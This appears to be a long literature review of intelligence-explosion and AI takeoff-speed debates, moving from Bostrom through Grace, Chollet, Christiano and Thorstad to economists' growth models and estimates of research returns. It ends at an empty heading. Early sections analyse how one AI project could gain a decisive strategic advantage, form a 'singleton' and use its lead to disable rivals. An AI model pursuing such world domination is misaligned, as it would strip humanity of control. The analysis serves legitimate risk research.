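Bostrom therefore needs to defend his judgement that bottlenecks would be weak during a takeoff. He supports it mainly with the ease of buying computers, the amount of text available for machines to read, and the gains he expects from better software. He says little about how much computing AI researchers need for their experiments. He lists computing power among the things a project would buy to speed up its work, but doesn't ask what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the number of machines they used for experiments.

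### What world domination requires

Takeoff speed matters most for Bostrom's next chapter, where he asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Such a project might then establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Whether one project could complete its takeoff before a rival starts depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. Bostrom estimates typical gaps from six technologies that the Cold War superpowers raced to develop. The second country followed the first by 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting days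 would almost certainly finish before any rival's had begun. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably advance together, and for lengths in between, either could happen.

A moderate takeoff might still give one project a decisive lead, because the gap between projects can widen as growth accelerates. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. Its rival is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival.

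If a hardware shortage stretched the leader's last three months to two years, the rival would pass its own crossover 18 months before the leader finished. The leader might still win, especially if most of its growth came at the end or if it owned most of the scarce machines. But it could no longer count on finishing before anyone else started to accelerate, and its rivals would have more time to copy or steal its methods. A bottleneck could therefore undermine the case for a single dominant project even if the world still reached superintelligence within a few years.

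### Grace's objection to overhangs

Grace thinks the chapter's case for a fast takeoff is weak. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, she objects that the overhangs are one-off gains that developers will probably have used up before AI reaches human level. If buying more computers makes a system better, its developers have a strong reason to buy them while it is still below human level. The same applies to content, since a machine that reads very quickly would probably have read most of the internet before it understood text as well as a person does. Grace accepts that hardware may keep improving, but argues that this would help any software project and gives no special reason to expect a sudden jump in AI.

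She argues that without the overhangs, the case rests on a huge increase in optimization power, and she doubts that a single project would reach the crossover as easily as Bostrom supposes. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of that time, and the company's next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products helped with nearly everything its staff did. A growing project can also keep depending on the rest of the world, since it may trade with other firms and use their inventions.

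Grace also looked for evidence that more effort speeds up progress in renewable energy, where government research funding rose steeply around 1980. She found surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of progress. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, cites this as a reason for doubt about the crossover. The finding covers only one technology, and funding for human researchers is a poor guide to what would happen if the technology did the research. But it does count against the assumption that a surge of outside interest would speed up progress by a similar amount.

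Participants in the reading group offered two replies on Bostrom's behalf. The first was that the ability to use a resource might arrive suddenly. If a machine can't understand text at all below some threshold, it can't use the text on the internet until it crosses that threshold. The participant who suggested this recognised that one then has to explain why the ability would arrive so suddenly. The second reply was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers. This would make a great difference to a few people in a basement, but much less to a project that already had a government's budget.

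On content, later events have supported Grace. Developers trained language models on a large part of the public internet well before the models could do a human researcher's work, so little of that overhang remains for a human-level system to use. On hardware, Bostrom has a better reply than either of those from the reading group. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that trained an AI able to do its researchers' jobs could then use the same machines to run many copies, even if it had already bought every chip it could afford. This would still be a one-off gain, but it would come when AI reached the level of human researchers, which is when Bostrom's argument requires it.

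In his model, a gain of that kind speeds up a takeoff without changing the shape of its growth curve. If ten times as many copies supply ten times the optimization power, every time in the table shrinks to a tenth. Growth that would have taken ten years takes one, which could matter greatly to a rival or a government. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence still grows linearly, but ten times as fast. The extra copies would supply that much useful effort only if they had enough computing left over for their experiments.

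## Philosophers and computer scientists reply (2014 to 2024)

Academic critics of *Superintelligence* mostly accepted Bostrom's equation, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals effort divided by recalcitrance, but they doubted that recalcitrance would stay low as a system grew more intelligent.

### Benthall on the limits of prediction

Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for an answer in statistical theory. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues from four premises:

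1. A system becomes more intelligent in a field only by getting better at predicting what happens there.
2. It can do so in four ways: by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data.
3. Accuracy and speed have ceilings, and a system has no intelligent way to choose its own starting assumptions.
4. Better data and faster hardware have to come from outside the system.

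He concludes that rewriting its own algorithms could not carry a system through an intelligence explosion.

The formal part uses Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

In Bayes' rule, H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. Once a system applies the rule exactly, it can't become more accurate, and its hardware limits its speed. Benthall therefore says the recalcitrance of accuracy and speed becomes infinite at those limits. He also puts the recalcitrance of the prior at infinity, because the prior by definition contains only what the system has not learned from data, so a better one would be a matter of luck. He lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown, because it depends on the system's surroundings.

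Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads four times in four throws. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of tails on the next throw is exactly one in six. A faster computer would reach that answer sooner, but only more throws could improve the estimate.

The premise about priors is the weak one. Yudkowsky uses coins too, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. If heads and tails alternate for sixteen throws, the rule that gave one in six now gives even odds, while a person confidently expects heads. Both predictions use the same data, but the person considers more kinds of pattern. AI researchers spend much of their time on improvements of this sort, since a network's architecture affects which patterns it learns easily. They find better architectures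 by running experiments, and an AI that designed its own successor could do the same.

Benthall also doesn't estimate how far existing systems are from his ceilings. He says his argument isn't decisive, and that rising costs for data and hardware would curtail an explosion only if the environment imposed them. He wrongly claims that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. At most, Benthall shows that self-improvement confined to a system's own algorithms would end early. It could continue if the system also collected data and bought machines, so he suggests that regulators of hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms.

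### Chollet on environments and linear science

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, reached a stronger conclusion in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). His essay can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Any mind solves problems only with the help of a particular body, environment and culture.
2. Those surroundings, rather than brains, are what now hold intelligence back.
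3. Self-improving systems already exist, such as science, investment and factories that make better factory robots. In each, some other part becomes a bottleneck, and progress is linear or levels off.
4. AI will therefore join a loop that civilisation has been running for a long time, without changing its pace much.

If he is right, an intelligence explosion never starts. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of its environment but says this doesn't establish how much it needs. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Go is a favourable case, because a computer can generate as many games as it needs but can't generate the results of a drug trial that way.

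He replies to the third step that the world economy has grown exponentially, which it could not have done if every loop were linear. He says that people work around shortages, so running out of wheat in 1200 did not stop growth. This disproves the claim that bottlenecks always make growth linear, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of growth, since the economy had centuries to find substitutes.

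On the second step, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still run their experiments on ordinary computers. He suggests that AI progress might then go 50 times faster, partly because they would choose smaller experiments. In the 100-hour project, they would have to cut the ten hours of experiments to just under two. He offers no evidence that they could, and even by his own estimate, slow experiments would eliminate 95% of the possible gain. But progress would still be much faster than Chollet expects, since he thinks its pace would not change.

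Chollet's evidence about science has a different problem. In his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, he had already argued that science advances linearly although the number of scientists grows exponentially. He reasonably rejects patent counts as a measure because they track how many people work in a field. But whether progress is linear depends on the unit. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, progress is linear when measured in doublings and exponential when measured in transistors. Applying his pattern to AI requires knowing how much a unit of progress adds to the supply of AI researchers, and his examples from physics and medicine can't show that.

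Chollet has since changed his mind about how quickly AI is improving, but apparently not about an intelligence explosion, judging by his public statements. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, his test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. He called the result a genuine breakthrough. His point about loops doesn't depend on how capable a particular system is. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he grants that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

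### Christiano on gradual acceleration

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that AI would enter the existing economy step by step, but he expected progress to speed up enormously. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. Developers would put this earlier system to work because it would be valuable, so progress would already be faster by the time the better one arrived.

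Under a test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output.

The step from chimpanzees to humans is an obvious counterexample, because a modest change in brains vastly increased what the species could do. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they were far worse at both than a slightly different animal might have been. AI developers do aim for useful abilities, so he expects those to improve more smoothly. His argument is weaker if some ability is of little use until it is nearly complete.

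Christiano's takeoff is slower than Bostrom's because he adds the intermediate systems, not because he assumes a shortage. But a gradual start would affect bottlenecks, because companies that earned money from the early systems would have years to order chips and build power stations. They would also use up much of Bostrom's hardware overhang in advance, as Grace had argued.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

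The longest philosophical critique is by David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and attacks only the growth that is supposed to follow. His case runs as follows:

1. The hypothesis requires accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.
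2. Growth so fast and so prolonged is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
3. Ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks appear, physical constraints tighten, and extra hardware adds less and less intelligence.
4. Chalmers and Bostrom do not offer enough evidence to overcome these obstacles.

Thorstad concludes that nobody should place much confidence in the singularity hypothesis, but he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. The published abstract calls the growth assumptions "undersupported", while his earlier working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), uses the stronger word "implausible".

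He uses world population as an example to warn against extrapolating a growth curve. A famous 1960 paper fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, no matter who is fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI would not stop ideas from getting harder to find. He cites falling research productivity in medicine, farming and computer chips. But the comparison leaves out a feedback loop, in which each discovery may add to the research workforce. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, progress accelerates even as each doubling gets harder, provided the difficulty rises more slowly than the workforce. Thorstad notes that some defenders already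 include diminishing returns in their models.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies the tenfold limit from the 100-hour project to the parts of an algorithm. He adds that mines, chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and that nobody should expect all of them to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against an overnight takeoff. In his discussion he writes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he writes that one is "enough to halt an intelligence explosion", and he gives no further argument for this stronger claim. A tenfold speed-up that then stops is a halt by his standard, but years of progress could have taken place in months before it stopped.

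Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

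For the two games, though, the straight line comes partly from the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead corresponding to expected odds of ten to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither Elo nor the odds is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The relevant quantity for an explosion is how much faster AI research goes, which chess ratings don't measure.

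### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers had claimed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. The only support Thorstad finds for this in Chalmers's *The Singularity* is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggests that a small difference in their design ability determined whether they produced a computer or nothing of importance.

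Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the relation holds over many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also infers skill at design from intelligence, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. These objections are convincing, and they leave the proportionality thesis without evidence, but they don't show that it is false.

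Thorstad disputes Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance. He accepts that brain emulations, larger stores of knowledge and more hardware would all bring improvements, but sees no reason to expect them to lead to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he argues, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". But no one has read it all, and a machine that had might make connections that specialists miss. Thorstad also thinks that appealing to a single missing insight, or to a sudden shift to general reasoning, only restates the original hope.

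His third charge is that Bostrom misreads history. Bostrom's worked example assumes a doubling every 18 months from roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He is right that effort was not constant, but he infers that hardware's recalcitrance was rising, when in Bostrom's units it was falling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years while effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort behind each added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000.

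In other words, each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. Eth and Davidson's loop stops accelerating only when the increase reaches 100%. If research effort had grown in step with transistor counts, the exponent p in the growth equation would have been about 1.8. In theory, that is high enough for an explosion, ignoring the time needed to build factories. Thorstad's conclusion that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth therefore depends on his claim that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware.

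### How far away the physical limits are

Most of the physical constraints Thorstad cites are near-term. Packing in more transistors makes chips hard to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. For these reasons most experts expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, to end soon if it hasn't already. Its end would hinder a takeoff that relied on better chips but wouldn't affect a software-only explosion.

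Physics sets other limits, which are much further away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be using some 240,000 times the minimum. Silicon will stop improving well before it reaches that minimum, because current leaks and wires have resistance. In principle, reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could go below Landauer's limit.

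Heat escapes only through surfaces, so engineers can't stack chips into a solid block. The H100 already gives off most of its heat through about eight square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Spreading the chips out makes signals take longer to travel between them. Light travels ten centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor, and takes 3,000 cycles to cross a 300-metre data centre.

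The brain is subject to the same physics and has much slower parts. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal needs over a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 250 kilometres in that time. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a human-level mind using that little power is physically possible. A one-gigawatt data centre that matched the brain's efficiency could run 50 million of them. Landauer's limit does not rule out that efficiency, though engineers may never reach it.

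A distant ceiling also has hardly any effect on the early part of a growth curve. Take the explosive case dA/dt = A² and add a ceiling K:

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K), with A = 1 at the start.

Without a ceiling, A grows tenfold in 0.90 units of time. This is still 0.90 with a ceiling of a million times the starting level, and rises to 0.92 with a ceiling of 100 times and 1.05 with a ceiling of 20 times. Even the lowest of these ceilings makes the first tenfold gain take only 16% longer. A critic who cites a physical limit as an argument against an early explosion therefore has to show that the limit is close to the starting level.

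Physical limits rule out a literal singularity. Signal delay sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and finite matter and energy cap the total gains. Ord proves that this cap alone would be enough. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that growth must end when a mind runs out of atoms and usable energy. He rejects the inference that such a mind is therefore safe, which he calls "bounded, therefore harmless", because a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

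### Replies to the philosophers

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. This is a much weaker claim than Thorstad's definition, which requires sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the critics' objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

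Their model assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected, much as Thorstad does in his fifth reason, that doubling the time a chatbot spends on a question does not make its answer twice as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies would work on different tasks, and that a laboratory able to duplicate Ava, an imaginary talented researcher, might do better than one that hired more people, since each new recruit would on average be less able than the last. The reader thought this would work for a few copies, but that the staff of a company made up entirely of Avas would all have the same blind spots.

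In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The example supports doubts about how much running many copies of an AI would help. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech, which AI copies could avoid, but faster communication would not give identical copies different ideas.

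*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also accepts part of the critics' case. It treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how each side defines an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the most demanding definition. He welcomes attempts to argue for catastrophic risk without an intelligence explosion, but says they have more to prove. Anyone who falls back on a weaker definition must explain how one AI, or a group of them, could still take control when rivals and governments had more time to react.

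## Economists turn the objection into a growth model (from 2017)

Thorstad took his argument about bottlenecks from economists, whose growth models include both of his main obstacles. One number in these models measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and another measures how much a scarce input holds back everything else. If both numbers were known for AI research, economists could use the models to work out whether and when an intelligence explosion would stall.

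### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation that later writers have applied to AI. In the form that Tadepalli uses, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
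- λ, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed research effort keeps raising A by the same percentage each year. If β is 1, it raises A by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

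Whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. For A to grow at a steady rate, R has to grow too, and the two rates are then linked by

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/β

In an economy where only people do research, population growth therefore limits progress in the long run. AI could remove that limit, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R (and absorbing the constant into δ) gives

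dA/dt = δ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = A^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates only if p is above 1, which requires λ to be larger than β and r to be above 1.

r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, r is 0.63 if each doubling of A takes three times as much effort as the last, 1.71 if it takes one and a half times as much, and exactly 1 at the tipping point.

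Close to the threshold, the exact value of r has only a modest effect at first. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 7% more if r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes two months, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 months in the first case and 28 months in the second. Only the first case is an explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, but most governments would consider both fast.

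### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues assembled the best-known evidence about β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity as the percentage growth of technology divided by the number of researchers. For the United States as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Thorstad's figure for the growing research effort needed to make computer chips denser also comes from this paper.

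Research productivity measured in this way falls whenever β is above zero, whether r is above or below 1, so these declines are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they look. For chips, where each doubling took only slightly more effort than the last, r is about 5, far above the threshold.

The value of r for the whole economy is very different. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and β = 3 from Bloom and colleagues, which makes r one third. Each doubling of technology then takes eight times as much research as the last. The two values differ partly because they describe doublings of different things. Chip makers doubled transistor counts every two years or so, while doubling what an entire economy gets from its workers and machines takes decades. A value of r from one field therefore can't be applied to another, so AI software needs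 its own estimate.

### Tasks as weak links

So far R has been a single quantity, which assumes that any kind of research effort can replace any other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones instead divide work into many tasks. Machines do the tasks that firms have automated, and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

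For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and an economy starts by spending equal amounts on two groups of tasks. Machines do the first group and become twice as productive every year, while people do the second and improve by 1% a year. Output grows by 34% in the first year but only 1.1% in the tenth. By then the machines are about a thousand times as productive as they were at the start, but output has only slightly more than doubled. The machines' tasks have become so cheap that they account for about 0.1% of spending.

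This is a version of Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth expand. Growth then depends, as Aghion and colleagues put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

In the example, the machines never take over new tasks. If firms keep automating, the outcome depends on two opposing effects. Machines do more of the work, but each task they take over becomes cheaper and makes up a smaller share of the economy. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and the owners of machines end up with about a third of all income. Workers still earn the other two thirds, even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks. This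 could help explain why growth stayed fairly constant through most of the twentieth century despite continual automation.

The same reasoning applies to research. If AI can do only some research tasks and people must do the rest, research effort can't keep growing in proportion to A, and an r above 1 isn't enough. Aghion and colleagues say that this can prevent explosive growth. But Jones and Tonetti point out that the 2017 paper also allows for an explosion if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. The argument therefore depends on whether there is some essential task that AI can't do, and on how long that remains true.

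### The ceiling

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output could rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while the rest stayed as they were. Let M be the output of the tasks that become unlimited and N the output of the others. Write ρ for (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^ρ = aN^ρ + bM^ρ

where a and b are weights. The ceiling follows in three steps:

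1. In a competitive market, the first group's share of total cost is s = bM^ρ/Y^ρ. The other group's share is therefore 1 − s = aN^ρ/Y^ρ.
2. As M grows without limit, M^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. Output approaches a maximum, Y_max, for which Y_max^ρ = aN^ρ.
3. Dividing by Y^ρ gives (Y_max/Y)^ρ = 1 − s, and so

Y_max / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at half of all the work people are paid for, roughly what a remote worker could do on a computer. That makes s one third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, they report a gain of 18%, though the formula gives 19%.

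The table shows the largest possible multiple of present output for three values of s. The bottom row corresponds to another of their cases, in which machines can never do the last 5% of tasks.

| Share of cost that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% (nearly everything) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

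The ceiling is low for any of these values of σ when s is small, but when s is large it depends mostly on σ and disappears as σ approaches 1. The formula also gives a tenfold limit for the 100-hour research project, where s = 90% and σ = 0.5. Thinking makes up a far larger share of AI research than software does of the economy, so the low ceiling on GDP from unlimited software doesn't imply a low ceiling on AI research.

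Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace workers. The preferred average in one review is 0.3, and more recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ for tasks should be lower than these estimates, because some of the measured replacement comes from firms automating new tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. One would expect such a fall if σ were below 1. This is reasonable evidence about the economy as a whole, but it does not measure how easily one input replaces another inside an AI company.

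The ceiling also holds only for a fixed list of tasks that AI can do. If AI learned to do more kinds of work, s would rise, and so would the ceiling. A low ceiling today therefore can't show that growth will stay slow without a forecast of how quickly the list will lengthen.

### How long the weak links would last

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that automating intelligence could well speed up economic growth, but that weak links would delay most of the gain. Growth in the United States has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. He notes, much as Thorstad does, that the gains from computers have lagged far behind the growth in transistors, and he attributes this to the need for somebody to decide what to compute. He expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the remaining human tasks.

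Jones and Tonetti use this argument to estimate dates. In their model, new ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks, including research tasks, which produces more ideas. They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, with their productivity at each task growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

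| | Like American business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Outcome if machines can eventually do everything | Explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The gain was 19% in an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The second case is deliberately extreme, since it begins with growth at about twice the actual rate, but the explosion still takes 40 years. It takes 23 years in a simplified version of the model that leaves out much of the effect of weak links.

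If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth does not explode in either case and eventually falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. But in the American-business case, growth looks the same for the first 75 years whether or not an explosion follows, so nobody could use growth statistics from those years to tell which future was coming.

Jones and Tonetti's counterpart to r combines how hard ideas are to find with how much those ideas affect automation. They report a value of 2.06 for the computer-industry case and 0.95 for the American-business case. The second figure is less secure, because the parameter values printed in their draft give about 1.1, which is on the other side of the threshold. The draft carries a warning that its numbers may change.

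The forecasts' dates also depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, though the general claim that weak links slow growth does not. Nobody had a record of which tasks firms had automated and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to compile one from published sources, a step they call "heroic". ChatGPT put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Halving the resulting rate of automation lowers their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

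Readers have drawn different conclusions from this work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents Jones's essay as a reason to expect small effects on growth in the medium term, even if AI improves very quickly. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he attributes to Jones. He thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

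Both discuss economic growth. An intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies while hospitals, building sites and courts carried on at their usual pace, with little effect on GDP until later. Jones accepts that slow growth doesn't necessarily mean low risk. He warns that weak links may even make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

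### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson applied this kind of growth model to AI takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could do all of them.

In Davidson's model, the share of tasks an AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train it. Takeoff therefore lasts as long as it takes effective compute to grow from the amount the first system needs to the amount the second needs. If the second system needed 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. If growth sped up along the way to a hundredfold a year, takeoff would end sooner.

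Davidson expected the speed to rise because AI companies would spend more on training as their systems became more useful, and because AI would take over a growing share of the research on both chips and algorithms. He treated research tasks as complements, so automating the first few would help only a little. Tadepalli lists the report among three models that set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Davidson's central estimate was a takeoff of about three years.

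This is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions. Davidson's model contains weak links much like those in Jones and Tonetti's, but its takeoff lasts years rather than decades. Part of the difference is that Davidson measures the time until AI can do all cognitive tasks, not until the economy puts it to use. The rest comes mainly from the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti infer from past decades and Davidson ties to the growth of effective compute. His approach has the advantage of using a quantity that AI companies are increasing, but nobody had good evidence about how much more of it full automation would need.

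### Estimates of r for software

Since nobody can yet observe a fully automated research loop, researchers estimate r from historical data. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubled every year while research effort grew by 50% a year, r would be 1.71, but if research effort also doubled every year, r would be 1.

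Tadepalli has collected the published figures for software. They come from the two Forethought reports (by Eth and Davidson, and by Davidson and Houlden), *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The last column of the table uses each central estimate to show how much research effort a doubling takes compared with the previous doubling.

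| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range | Effort for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.8 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | 1.2 to 2 times |

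Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a published standard error. Three of the five ranges include values both above and below 1, the range for language models is just above 1, and Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1.

One reason is that r is a ratio, so errors in either of its parts affect it. In computer vision, the computing needed to reach a given score on a standard test has halved about every 9 months, but the 95% confidence interval is 4 to 25 months. Even if researchers knew exactly how fast research effort had grown, that range would leave r uncertain by a factor of about six.

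An error of that size can move the estimate of r across the threshold, because AI companies have been expanding their research effort at rates similar to the rate at which their software improves, which puts the ratio near 1. The same error would hardly matter if r were 20 or 0.02.

Ideas may also actually run out at different rates in chess programs and language models, since the two improve through different methods. The language-model estimate deserves the most weight, because language models would probably do the research in an intelligence explosion. But they have a much shorter history than chess programs, and the low end of their estimated range is only just above 1.

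These figures also come from a period when researchers' computing power grew almost every year. If the extra hardware produced some of the progress, an estimate that counts only the researchers' effort overstates what r would be with a fixed stock of hardware.

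## Whether fixed computing power would stop an explosion in software (2025)

In March 2025 Eth and Davidson argued that software progress could keep speeding up even if researchers' computing power stopped growing. Sceptics reply that AI researchers would run short of computing power for their experiments. The severity of the shortage would depend largely on σ, which here measures how easily thinking can replace computing power.

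### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

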